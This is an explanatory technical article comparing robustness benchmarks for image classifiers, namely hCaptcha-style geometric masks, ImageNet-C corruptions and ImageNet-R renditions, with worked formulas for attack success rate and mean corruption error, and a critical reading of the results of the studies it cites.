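# Black-box robustness suites for vision models: geometric masks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R compared

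## Testing an image classifier from the outside

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and chooses the name of the object in it from a fixed list. On ordinary photographs, the best classifiers choose correctly from a thousand names nearly 90% of the time. They do much worse on some pictures that people still recognise easily, such as a photograph covered by a see-through pattern or full of noise, or a painting of a familiar animal. A robustness suite is a fixed set of altered images, or a set of rules for altering images, that researchers use to measure how often a model makes such mistakes.

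Take a photograph of a red fox. Someone lays a grid of half-transparent coloured triangles over the whole frame, and a classifier that had named the fox correctly now returns another class. The fox is still there, in shifted colours, behind edges and corners that have nothing to do with it, so the failure suggests that the classifier cannot separate an object from a pattern lying in front of it. Random noise brings no new shapes into the photograph but wrecks its fine detail, and a classifier that fails on the noisy fox probably leaned on fur texture and other small-scale cues. With an oil painting of a fox, nothing covers or degrades the picture at all. A failure there suggests that the model learned what photographs of foxes look like, which is a narrower thing than what foxes look like. (These are guesses about causes. A wrong label comes with no reason attached.)

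Geometric masks, the computed corruptions of ImageNet-C and the renditions of ImageNet-R turn these cases into suites of tens of thousands of images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper from ETH Zurich, reports tests of 36 models on all three families, as well as on random colour shifts and cut-out objects pasted onto artificial backgrounds. The red fox comes from the paper's opening figure, where a classifier gets it wrong under a triangle mask at opacity 128, on a scale from 0 (invisible) to 255 (solid).

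### The ImageNet task

The masks, corruptions and renditions all take their object names from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. The classification task uses 1,000 of its classes. Since 2012, it has had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The organisers withhold the test labels, so researchers mostly score their models on the validation images, as Zimmerli and colleagues do. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) still uses the validation images as its clean reference and includes ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R among its tests of altered input.

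The photographs came from Flickr and image search engines. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then voted on whether each one showed the intended class. Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, so the labels are good in that sense. But each image has only one correct label, even if it shows several objects, and the classes are finely divided. They include 120 dog breeds and separate classes for red, kit, Arctic and grey foxes. The original challenge softened this by letting an algorithm submit several guesses per image and scoring the best one. Zimmerli and colleagues count one guess per image, so labelling a masked red fox "grey fox" counts the same as labelling it "teapot".

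### How the models learned

Nine of the 36 models are supervised, which means that every training image comes with a class name and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the names. ResNet50, a network design from 2015, is the usual baseline. In this comparison it learned only from the 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs.

Another eleven count as self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes two main approaches to training such models. In one, the network fills in hidden parts of an image. The other relies on comparisons between images, for instance by rewarding the network when it produces matching outputs for two crops of the same photograph. DINOv2, a family of models from Meta trained on 142 million images, mostly uses comparisons.

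The remaining sixteen are image-text models, which learn from pictures paired with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known of these, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs from the internet. CLIP converts each image and each caption in a batch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares every image with every caption, which makes N × N comparisons for a batch of N pairs. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved over a billion comparisons. Zimmerli and colleagues call these models "contrastive" because training pulls true pairs together and pushes the others apart. Siméoni and colleagues call them "weakly supervised" because a caption is a loose sort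 of label.

The group names are imprecise. Zimmerli and colleagues list the BEiTv2 models as self-supervised, although these were further trained on ImageNet labels, and they put PaliGemma, a model that handles both images and text, in the same group. An average over this group therefore includes some models that learned their features without labels and others whose features depend substantially on labels.

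### Zero-shot classification and trained layers

A purely self-supervised model outputs an embedding, not a class name such as "red fox". To get a class name, researchers freeze the network and train one layer on top with the labelled ImageNet training photographs. This layer, a linear classifier, computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each class and returns the class with the largest sum. Zimmerli and colleagues trained such layers for three of their models (DINOv1, ViT-MAE and PaliGemma).

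An image-text model can skip this step. In zero-shot classification, CLIP embeds a short text for each of the thousand classes, such as "a photo of a red fox", then embeds the image and returns the class whose text embedding is closest to the image's. This procedure uses no ImageNet training photographs.

The wording of the texts affects accuracy. ImageNet has one class for crane the bird and another for crane the machine, and the word alone doesn't show which is meant. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the class name alone, and another 3.5 points by averaging over 80 different templates. Zimmerli and colleagues used a single template, which probably lowers their CLIP models' accuracy by a few points on ordinary photographs. They measured 70.8% for OpenAI's ViT-L-14 version of CLIP. Radford and colleagues had reported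 76.2% for their best model, but that model also used a higher image resolution. A template that begins "a photo of" is also wrong for every painting in ImageNet-R. This likely does less harm than one might expect, since all the candidate texts contain the same false words and the model only has to rank them.

Comparing a zero-shot model with one that has a trained layer introduces a confound. A layer trained on ImageNet photographs can fit regularities in how those photographs look, and altered images may break those regularities. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP models much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy. On unaltered images, however, a fully trained linear layer beat the zero-shot procedure by 10 to 25 points on most of the datasets they tried. So when a CLIP model and a DINOv2 model score differently on a suite, some of the gap may come from the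 classification step rather than the features. Siméoni and colleagues avoid this by training a linear layer on ImageNet for every self-supervised and image-text model in their comparison.

### What "black-box" covers

A white-box test gives the tester the model's architecture, weights and gradients. The gradients are the most useful of these because they show how to change each pixel to increase the model's error fastest. An attacker can use them to alter a photo of a fox so that it looks unchanged but the model assigns it to another class. A black-box test uses none of this information, but researchers apply the term to at least three quite different procedures.

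In a query-based attack, the tester sends an image of a fox to the model, checks the output, adjusts the image and sends it again, until the predicted label changes or the allowed number of queries runs out. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish score-based attacks, which use the model's probabilities, from the harder decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. Both kinds produce an image tailored to one model.

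In a transfer-based attack, the tester runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and then gives the resulting image to the target, without querying the target to build it. This can work because images that fool one network often fool others. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) collected 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based methods, all of which search for a change too small for people to notice.

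Geometric masks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R all use fixed alterations, with no search that adjusts the images in response to a model's answers. For example, the tester lays the same triangles over the fox whether the model is ResNet50 or CLIP. Zimmerli and colleagues use the word "attacks" throughout, but it does not imply an adversary who adapts. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, explicitly distinguishes the benchmark from worst-case adversarial changes. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) makes the same distinction between average-case and worst-case performance.

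Fixed alterations make models easy to compare, because every model gets the same images and anyone can rerun the test. They provide little evidence about security, since a model that handles every mask in a suite may still fail on a change that someone found by searching against that model. Testing does become slightly adaptive when a tester tries many patterns and keeps the most damaging one. Zimmerli and colleagues adapted their test in this limited way when they chose the mask for their study of human vision from a small set because it had the highest success rates against some of their models.

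### Large changes to a recognisable object

Query-based and transfer-based attacks keep their changes tiny, so the right answer is not in dispute. Masks, corruptions and renditions can make large, plainly visible changes, so a label such as "red fox" stays correct only if people can still recognise the object. Without that condition the score would mean nothing, because every classifier fails on a solid grey rectangle.

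*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes two versions of this rule. Under "content-preserving perturbation", the attacker is given an image and may change it in any way that preserves its content. Under "content-constrained input", the attacker may supply any image that contains the required thing, such as a cat. The masked fox and the noisy fox are content-preserving changes to an existing photograph. The painted fox, which was not made from a photograph, is a content-constrained input.

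Zimmerli and colleagues checked whether people still recognise the object under one of their harshest masks, a seven-by-seven grid of hexagons. Six people sorted images into ten classes, with 25 images at each of four opacities and no time limit. ResNet50 classified a larger set of images into the same ten classes.

| Opacity of the mask | People, % correct | ResNet50, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mask) | 100.00 | 99.90 |
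| 64 | 97.33 | 89.32 |
| 96 | 96.00 | 52.05 |
| 128 | 93.33 | 26.17 |

The condition holds well enough for this pattern, and the gap at opacity 128 is far too wide to be explained by unreadable pictures. The check is small, though. People made ten errors in 150 answers at opacity 128, and the ten classes tested look nothing alike. Only one is a dog breed, so a participant who could make out only "some dog" could still answer correctly. The full task has 120 dog breeds and four kinds of fox, so people would probably also fail on some of the heavily masked images that models get wrong.

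### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Write $C(x)$ for the class that the model returns for image $x$, $y$ for the true class, and $N$ for the number of images:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of images with } C(x) = y}{N}$$

Across the 36 models it runs from 52.3% (ViT-MAE) to 87.2% (a large Swin v2 and a large BEiT). With a spread like that, accuracy on the altered images is a poor guide to robustness, since ViT-MAE would score badly on masked images even if the masks did nothing. *RobustBlack* (2024) gives this as its reason for using the attack success rate (ASR) instead. The ASR looks only at images that the model got right before the change, and gives the share of them that it gets wrong afterwards. With $A(x)$ for the altered version of $x$:

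$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of images with } C(x) = y \text{ and } C(A(x)) \neq y}{\text{number of images with } C(x) = y}$$

Lower is better. Zimmerli and colleagues take the definition from Dong and colleagues.

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and 600 of those 800 stay correct under a mask. The model misclassifies the other 200 of the 800 under the mask, so the ASR is 25%. The ASR excludes the 200 photographs that the model misclassified without the mask. If the model classifies 30 of those correctly under the mask, accuracy on the masked images rises from 60% to 63%, but the ASR stays at 25%.

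A weaker model might classify 600 photographs correctly and still get 480 of them right after masking. Its ASR is 20%, better than the other model's 25%, but it classifies only 48% of the masked images correctly (again ignoring images that become correct only after masking). Someone choosing a model to deploy might well prefer the one with the worse ASR. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports both ASR and accuracy after the attack for this reason. If the attack is applied only to images the model originally classified correctly, accuracy after the attack equals clean accuracy times (1 − ASR), which for the other model is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

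The ASR still depends partly on clean accuracy. Each model is tested only on the images it initially classified correctly, and a weak model's set probably consists mostly of easy ones, which may make the model look more robust than it is. Definitions also differ between papers. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides the number of successful alterations by all test images, which would turn the 25% above into 20%. The exact formula also requires an original for every altered image. ImageNet-R images, such as a painting of a fox, have no originals, so researchers approximate the ASR with the relative fall in accuracy from a clean set to the altered one.

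## Geometric masks: see-through patterns modelled on hCaptcha

Geometric masks began as a way to keep automated programs off websites. Many sites use a short test called a CAPTCHA to distinguish people from programs, often by asking visitors to pick out certain pictures. By 2024, image classifiers could solve Google's widely used reCAPTCHA as well as people could. A rival service, hCaptcha, was harder for them to solve, and one of its defences was to lay regular patterns of coloured shapes over the pictures. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) recreated those patterns and measured how much they impaired the classifiers of the time.

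A CAPTCHA has to work against every solver program, including ones its designer has never seen, so the designer can't rely on noise tuned to a single model. The change to the image can be visible, though, because a visitor who sees a bus behind a grid of pink circles will still click on the bus.

### From hCaptcha pictures to four masks

Jabary and colleagues collected 1,600 images from hCaptcha, labelled them by hand and ran several classifiers on them. The best one, an image-text model called EVA01-g-14, got 94.4% right. In the images the models got wrong, the researchers found faint noise and visible overlays of circles, diamonds, squares or words. They rebuilt the circles, diamonds and squares as masks, but left out the words because text overlays are easy to counter. They then added a fourth mask of their own, "knit", made of overlapping diamonds.

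To choose the settings, they tried many combinations of opacity, density (how many shapes there are and how deeply they nest) and extra gradient-based noise, using 5 to 20 images per combination. They looked for combinations that caused many errors in a CLIP model while leaving the picture similar to the original. The noise mostly made this trade-off worse, so they dropped it. They fixed the density at 70 on a scale up to 100 and kept opacities between 50 and 170.

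"Similar to the original" here means a high score on a weighted average of four image-comparison formulas, with weights that the researchers picked themselves. No people looked at the masked pictures in a controlled test, and Jabary and colleagues name a detailed human evaluation as future work. Their claim that people can still solve the masked pictures therefore rested on a computed proxy until Zimmerli and colleagues tested people a year later. (Two of the 2024 authors, Andreas Plesner and Roger Wattenhofer, also worked on that later study, so the masks and most of the evidence about them come from one laboratory.)

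### What a mask does to a pixel

Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, describes the masks as overlays whose opacity is an alpha value, the usual measure in computer graphics of how solid a layer is. Blending then works separately for red, green and blue. Write $I$ for the original brightness of a pixel, $M$ for the brightness of the shape on top of it and $O$ for the result, all on a scale from 0 to 255:

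$$O = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha M, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{opacity}}{255}$$

Outside the shapes, the pixel keeps its original value.

Take a pixel with value 200 under a black shape ($M = 0$) at opacity 128. Here $\alpha$ is about 0.502, so the result is 0.498 × 200, or about 100. A darker pixel next to it, with value 50, becomes about 25. The difference between the two has shrunk from 150 to 75, but the brighter one is still brighter. The same holds for any two pixels under the same shape, because the mask's colour cancels out:

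$$O_1 - O_2 = (1-\alpha)(I_1 - I_2)$$

The fox's whiskers and the outline of its ears are therefore still there, at half the contrast.

The shape creates a false edge along its border. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the value 200, and a black shape at opacity 128 covers only one of them. The covered pixel drops to about 100, which makes a sharp edge in a part of the picture that was flat. The size of this false edge is $\alpha(I - M)$, so it grows with opacity, from 50 levels at opacity 64 to 75 at 96 and 100 at 128. The real edges under the shape get fainter. Coloured shapes also change hues. Under a pure red shape at opacity 128, a grey pixel with values (200, 200, 200) becomes roughly (228, 100, 100).

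Very little information disappears in all this. Anyone who knows the mask's colour and opacity can turn the formula around:

$$I = \frac{O - \alpha M}{1-\alpha}$$

At opacity 128, this recovers the original pixel to within about one brightness level, with the remaining error due to rounding. If the shape is solid, $\alpha$ equals 1 and the denominator is zero, so the pixel cannot be recovered.

Solid occlusion therefore tests a different ability. If a black square hides the fox's head, a model has to recognise the animal from its body and tail, and people may fail too. A see-through mask leaves the whole fox in view and tests whether the model can separate it from a regular pattern in front of it. Jabary and colleagues expected people to find this easy because a predictable pattern, such as a grid, is easy to filter out. Zimmerli and colleagues blur the distinction somewhat by describing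 masks as "structured occlusions", but the difference does shrink at high opacities. At opacity 170, only a third of the original contrast remains under a shape.

### What the masks did to the models of 2024

Jabary and colleagues took their test images mainly from ImageNette, a set of roughly 10,000 images from ten visually distinct ImageNet classes. They made sets of 2,000 and 5,000 images, and a version of the whole collection shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, a standard CAPTCHA size.

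The experiment on 2,000 pictures is the easiest to interpret because it used only pictures that every model classified correctly without a mask, so the drop in accuracy equals the ASR. The table gives the results for two of the models. "ResNet" in the table is ResNet50x64, a much larger relative of the ResNet50 that Zimmerli and colleagues tested. ViT-H-14 is a large vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another.

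| Mask | Model | ASR at 20% opacity | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | ResNet | 19.7 | 32.4 | 45.4 | 59.9 |
| Circle | ViT-H-14 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 27.6 | 49.4 |
| Square | ResNet | 12.7 | 27.2 | 47.1 | 67.7 |
| Square | ViT-H-14 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 12.6 | 31.5 |
| Diamond | ResNet | 10.1 | 25.3 | 47.8 | 68.7 |
| Diamond | ViT-H-14 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 7.4 |

At 50% opacity, or about 128 on the 255-point scale, the diamond mask caused ResNet to fail on more than two thirds of the pictures and ViT-H-14 to fail on one in fourteen. The circle mask was the most damaging for most models.

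The knit mask was fairly harmless. Jabary and colleagues tested it on the set they describe as having 5,000 pictures, where even at 66% opacity it lowered five models' accuracy by only 8 to 28 percentage points. Circles at the same opacity lowered it by 63 to 80 points. At that opacity, the correct class also fell down each model's list of guesses, by 311 places on average under circles and by 9 under knit.

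These drops in points are a worse guide to robustness than an ASR. ResNet's accuracy fell by at most 63.4 points under both circles and squares, presumably because it had almost no correct answers left. ViT-H-14 could lose 80.2 points under circles only because it started out more accurate, so its larger drop doesn't show that it is more fragile than ResNet.

Shrinking the pictures made the masks harmful at much lower opacity. Circles at 20% opacity lowered accuracy by 64 points for ResNet and 21 for ViT-H-14, compared with 20 and 4 in the table above. Part of that difference probably comes from the choice of pictures, since the table covers only pictures that were easy for all the models. Still, a mask that looks mild on a full-sized photograph can severely reduce accuracy at CAPTCHA size.

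The rows for "Apple: ViT-H" and "ViT-H-14" are identical to the last decimal in the tables of clean accuracy and in the accuracy results for the 2,000 pictures and the shrunken collection. Two separately trained networks would not match so exactly on thousands of pictures, so the researchers most likely loaded the same network under two names. If so, the study covers one model fewer than it lists. The size of the second set is also doubtful, because every accuracy loss reported for it is a multiple of 0.2 points, as one would expect from 500 pictures rather than 5,000. In the thesis, Jabary reports the same figures but attributes them to a dataset covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

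These details do not affect the basic finding, because drops of 50 points or more do not depend on them. But the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest, because they cover a handful of models from 2024 or earlier and the comparison of 36 models has a better-documented design.

CAPTCHA researchers have not settled on visible masks either. Litman and Hajaj (2026), in *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, treat visible noise as a defect and try to minimise it. Their method uses a classifier's gradients to push a picture towards a chosen wrong class, and much of the improvement comes from choosing that class well. Making the classifier label a Shetland sheepdog a "sea lion" took 175 steps and left obvious noise, while "hognose snake" took 76 steps and about a sixth of the noise strength. Such pictures are more pleasant to look at than masked ones, but the designer has to compute each one against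 a particular classifier and make sure that a simple smoothing filter will not undo the change. A geometric mask needs no such computation, and the same mask works to some degree on every model that Jabary and colleagues tried.

### Reading a code such as 6-7-2 C1

The second version of the masks replaced the four named patterns with a generator that can draw many more. For experiments on a different question, Jabary generated 96 masks by varying the number of sides per shape, the number of shapes per row and column, the number of shapes nested inside one another, and whether they had colours. On classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, masks with four shapes per row and column and two nested shapes did the most damage. The number of sides made little difference in these tests, although triangles did slightly more damage than other shapes.

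Zimmerli and colleagues wrote these settings as a code. In "6-7-2 C1", 6 is the number of sides on each polygon, 7 is the number of positions in each row and column, 2 is the number of polygons at each position, one inside the other, and C1 is the colour scheme. The mask therefore has 49 positions and 98 hexagons, with 588 straight sides, each a potential false edge. On an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size, each position is about 32 pixels across. The triangle mask on the red fox was 3-4-2 C1, which has 16 positions, 32 triangles and only 96 sides.

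C2 and C3 are other colour schemes. C4, confusingly, is not a colour scheme but the 3-4-2 pattern turned by 45 degrees.

For their comparison of 36 models, Zimmerli and colleagues used only the circle mask from the first version, at opacities of 50, 80, 110 and 140. From the second version they used seven masks, made from five patterns, one of them at three opacities. The hexagon mask 6-7-2 C1 at opacity 128 was usually the harshest of the seven. All seven use colour scheme C1, and the training experiments below suggest that this matters.

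### People and models behind the hexagons

The human test described earlier used this hexagon mask on pictures from ImageNette. Zimmerli and colleagues ran five models on all of ImageNette under the same mask and let them choose only among the dataset's ten classes. One was a ResNet50 they had trained further on masked pictures.

| % correct | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
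| People | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| ResNet50 trained on masks | 99.1 | 97.4 | 87.2 |
| DINOv2-B | 99.3 | 95.8 | 86.5 |
| CLIP-ViT-B-16 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 69.1 |
| ViT-B-16-224 | 98.2 | 90.0 | 59.5 |
| ResNet50 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 26.2 |

In Zimmerli and colleagues' results, people beat all five models only at opacity 128. DINOv2-B, ViT-B-16-224 and the specially trained ResNet50 all scored higher than people at opacity 64, and the specially trained ResNet50 was still ahead at opacity 96. These results contradict the paper's statement that people were more robust at all opacity levels.

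The results also don't show that the models are better than people at the lower opacities. Six people judged 25 pictures at each opacity, and of those 150 answers, 4 were wrong at opacity 64, 6 at 96 and 10 at 128. If the answers were independent, a standard 95% interval for human accuracy would run from about 93% to 99% at opacity 64, from 92% to 98% at 96, and from 88% to 96% at 128. At opacities 64 and 96, the leading models fall inside the interval or a fraction of a point above it, so the test cannot distinguish them from people. At 128, the two best models fall just below the interval.

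Even these intervals are probably too narrow. If all six people saw the same 25 pictures, one unreadable picture could have caused six of the ten errors at opacity 128, and the 6-point gap between people and the best model, DINOv2-B, would equal about one and a half pictures. That lead is plausible but weakly supported. The 67-point human lead over the ordinary ResNet50 is not in doubt, and the leads of 24 points over the CLIP model and 34 over ViT-B-16-224 also look safe.

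Zimmerli and colleagues also state that the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people identified correctly, but 13% is those models' error rate on all the pictures. People and models did not see the same set, so nobody knows how often a model failed on a picture that a person got right. Running the models on the 25 pictures that people saw would have answered this with very little extra work.

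The choice of models matters too, because DINOv2-B is one of the smaller members of its family. In the full 1,000-class test with the same mask at opacity 128, its ASR was 60.2%, compared with 18.3% for DINOv2-G, the largest member. DINOv2-G would probably do much better than 86.5% on the ten-class task and might match the six people. So the experiment shows a large gap between people and some widely used models, but it is poor evidence for a general gap between human and machine vision.

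### Training a ResNet50 to see through masks

The specially trained ResNet50 did much better than the version without mask training, which got 26% right. Zimmerli and colleagues made three such networks by fine-tuning, or further training, a network that had already learned its task. They trained each for three passes through the ImageNet training photographs, with masks at opacity 64 on half of them. They used only the 3-4-2 triangle pattern in colour scheme C1 for the first network, and the same pattern in C1 and C2 for the second. For the third, they picked the pattern at random for each masked picture, again in C1 and C2.

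The first network was the one compared with people. Its training had not included hexagons, a seven-by-seven grid or an opacity above 64, but it still classified 87.2% of the pictures correctly under hexagons at opacity 128, so it had learned more than the positions of 32 particular triangles.

Tests with other patterns support this. All three networks had ASRs below 16% on masks of pentagons and of 20-sided polygons, which are close to circles, while the ordinary ResNet50 had ASRs of 38.7% and 46.8%. Changing the number of shapes per row or the depth of nesting also made little difference to the fine-tuned networks.

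Zimmerli and colleagues report that the networks also coped with rotation, but the evidence for this is weaker because the rotated mask was easy to begin with. It was the least effective mask they tried against the ordinary ResNet50, with an ASR of only 25.8%, probably because it leaves part of the picture uncovered.

The networks handled new colours less well. The network trained only on C1 failed more often on C2 and C3. Adding C2 to the training reduced errors on C2 and somewhat on C3, but all three networks still did worse on C3, which none had seen. The network trained with random patterns was the most robust. On two masks that differed from its training masks in sides, spacing, nesting and colour, it beat the other two by 18%.

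The blending formula suggests one way to think about this. Undoing a mask takes two numbers for each colour channel, the opacity and the shape's brightness. The fine-tuned networks handled a new opacity well and a new colour badly, so they may have learned to discount particular colours wherever they appear in a regular pattern. That would also explain why the shape hardly mattered. (Zimmerli and colleagues did not look inside the networks, so this is a guess.)

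If robustness to one colour scheme does not carry over to another, the 36-model comparison would miss this, because its seven masks differ in shape, spacing, nesting and opacity but share one colour scheme. A model whose training data included similar colours in similar overlays could look robust on all seven but fail on an eighth with a new palette. Repeating the comparison with C2 and C3 would show whether the ranking of the models depends on the palette.

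The fine-tuned networks were also less accurate on unaltered validation images, classifying 75% to 77% correctly, compared with 80.0% for the ordinary ResNet50. The experiment covers only one network design and has no error bars, so the size of each effect is uncertain. ETH-DISCO, the account under which the laboratory shares its code and models, has also released a CLIP model fine-tuned on hCaptcha-style masks, but without accuracy figures. It is therefore still unknown whether image-text models show the same weakness to new colours.

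### Masks among 22 other obfuscations

Zimmerli and colleagues tested the fine-tuned networks only on masks, so their results don't show whether such training helps with other kinds of altered images. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) partly addressed this question in an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*. They collected 22 alterations that resemble what people do to get banned images past Google's content filters. Some lay icons, text or other images over the picture. Others twist it, rotate blocks of it, or repaint it in another style.

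Their check that people can still recognise the objects was simpler than the six-person test. For each obfuscation, they looked for the settings that most reduced one strong classifier's accuracy, then inspected 50 examples by eye. If more than two were unrecognisable, they chose milder settings. They also made the task easier by merging 207 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones such as "dog", reasoning that even people struggle to tell more than 100 breeds apart in a heavily altered picture.

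The obfuscation most similar to the geometric masks is LowContrastTriangles. Stimberg and colleagues report accuracy on it for the best model from each of five families, ranging from 22.6% for an older convolutional network to 89.3% for a vision transformer, with CLIP at 70.6%. On an obfuscation that places the picture in perspective within another scene, CLIP came first with 82.2%, and the same vision transformer scored 71.5%. They suggest that CLIP's training images from the web may have included similar scenes, whereas overlaid triangles look less natural.

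Stimberg and colleagues reserved three obfuscations for testing, including these two, and trained networks on the other 19. Even small networks became accurate on the obfuscations used in their training, but the training had limited benefit on the three reserved ones. A large ResNet trained on all 19 did worse on those three than the bigger vision transformers and other recent networks trained without obfuscated images. Four methods designed to improve performance on unfamiliar data made no significant difference.

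This fits the colour result from the mask experiments. Training on an alteration helps a lot with close variants and much less with anything further away, but it is hard to tell in advance which alterations will count as close. Someone looking at the masks might well have expected new shapes to cause more trouble than new colours.

Stimberg and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 on the 19 obfuscations and tested it on eight other ImageNet test sets. Accuracy rose on all of them, including ImageNet-R, but the gains were fairly small. The largest gain was on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions resemble the obfuscations more than the changes in the other test sets do.

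## ImageNet-C: computed corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C is the standard test of how well image classifiers perform on poor-quality images. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by running the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through 15 programs that simulate common corruptions, such as sensor noise, a badly focused lens, fog or heavy JPEG compression. Each program runs at five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions and the suite has 3.75 million images.

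| Group | Main corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The four extra corruptions are for checking progress while tuning a model for robustness, so that the main 15 can be kept for the final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the main 15 because that would make a model look more robust than it is.

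A corrupted photograph of a fox still shows the same fox in the same pose and field, but with less detail or less reliable detail. The suite therefore measures very little besides tolerance of lost or degraded detail. The partial exceptions are snow and frost, which put something in front of the animal as a geometric mask does, and the elastic transformation, which stretches small regions of the picture.

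### What the programs do to a picture

YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of the original code with the settings for each severity. Gaussian noise is the simplest case. The program divides every colour value by 255, adds a random number drawn from a bell curve, cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, and multiplies by 255 again. Write $I$ for the original value, $O$ for the result, $z$ for a random draw from the standard bell curve and $\sigma$ for the strength of the noise:

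$$O = 255 \times \text{clip}\left(\frac{I}{255} + \sigma z,\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Severity changes only $\sigma$, which takes the values 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. On the 255-point scale, these are standard deviations of about 20, 31, 46, 66 and 97 brightness levels.

At severity 1, a value of 200 usually ends up between 180 and 220. At severity 5, a draw one standard deviation below the average gives 103, and one standard deviation above would give 297, which the program cuts to 255. At this severity, about 28% of values that start at 200 end up at 255 and another 2% at 0.

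Nobody can undo this noise, because every value received its own random draw, whereas a mask can be undone by anyone who knows its colour and opacity. Averaging can reduce the noise. Replacing each block of three by three pixels with its average leaves a ninth as many independent values and a third of the noise, so the standard deviation at severity 5 falls from 97 levels to about 32. With blocks of nine by nine pixels, it falls to about 11. But averaging also removes details smaller than the block, such as the fox's whiskers, though the fox's outline remains.

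Fog is much closer to a geometric mask. The program generates a different random cloud for every photograph and blends it in. For a photograph whose brightest value is 255, the result follows the same blending formula as the masks, with $\alpha$ going from 0.6 at severity 1 to 0.75 at severity 5. At severity 5, only a quarter of the original contrast remains, less than under a mask shape at opacity 170. But the cloud has no straight sides or corners, so it creates far fewer sharp false edges than a mask does.

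Some of the other corruptions are also severe at severity 5. Pixelation shrinks a 224-pixel-wide picture to 56 pixels and enlarges it again, and the contrast corruption reduces each pixel's difference from the picture's average colour to a twentieth of its original size. JPEG quality falls from 25 at severity 1 to 7 at severity 5, while ordinary photographs usually have a quality of 75 or more.

For some corruptions, the five severities are more like separate tests than points on a single scale, because the kind of distortion changes between levels. The elastic transformation skews and bends the whole picture at severities 1 and 2, then switches to fine ripples at 3, 4 and 5. Saturation, one of the benchmark's extra corruptions, drains colour at severities 1 and 2 and exaggerates it from 3 upwards.

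### Two scores scaled by AlexNet

Averaging 75 error rates directly would let the hardest corruptions dominate, so Hendrycks and Dietterich first divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

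and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet has an mCE of 100% by definition, and lower is better. AlexNet got 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise and 56.5% under increased brightness, so one percentage point of error under brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one under impulse noise.

A model can get a good mCE just by being accurate on ordinary photographs. The relative mCE addresses this by subtracting each model's clean error, $E_{\text{clean}}$, before dividing:

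$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Again, the final score is the average over the 15 corruptions.

The two measures can rank models differently, as in this invented example with a single corruption and a made-up baseline in place of AlexNet. The last column is the approximated ASR, the relative fall in accuracy. All figures are percentages.

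| Model | Clean error | Error on corrupted images | CE | Relative CE | Approximated ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
| A | 30 | 66 | 82.5 | 90 | 51.4 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 75 | 100 | 50.0 |

Model B makes fewer mistakes on the corrupted images, so it has the better CE. But it loses 40 points of accuracy while A loses 36, so A has the better relative CE. B also has the better approximated ASR in this case, because it started with more correct answers and lost a slightly smaller share of them.

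Real networks produced very similar results in 2019. The next table gives the published clean error, mCE and relative mCE for four of them. The other two columns are calculated from those scores and AlexNet's published error rates, so they may be off by a few tenths.

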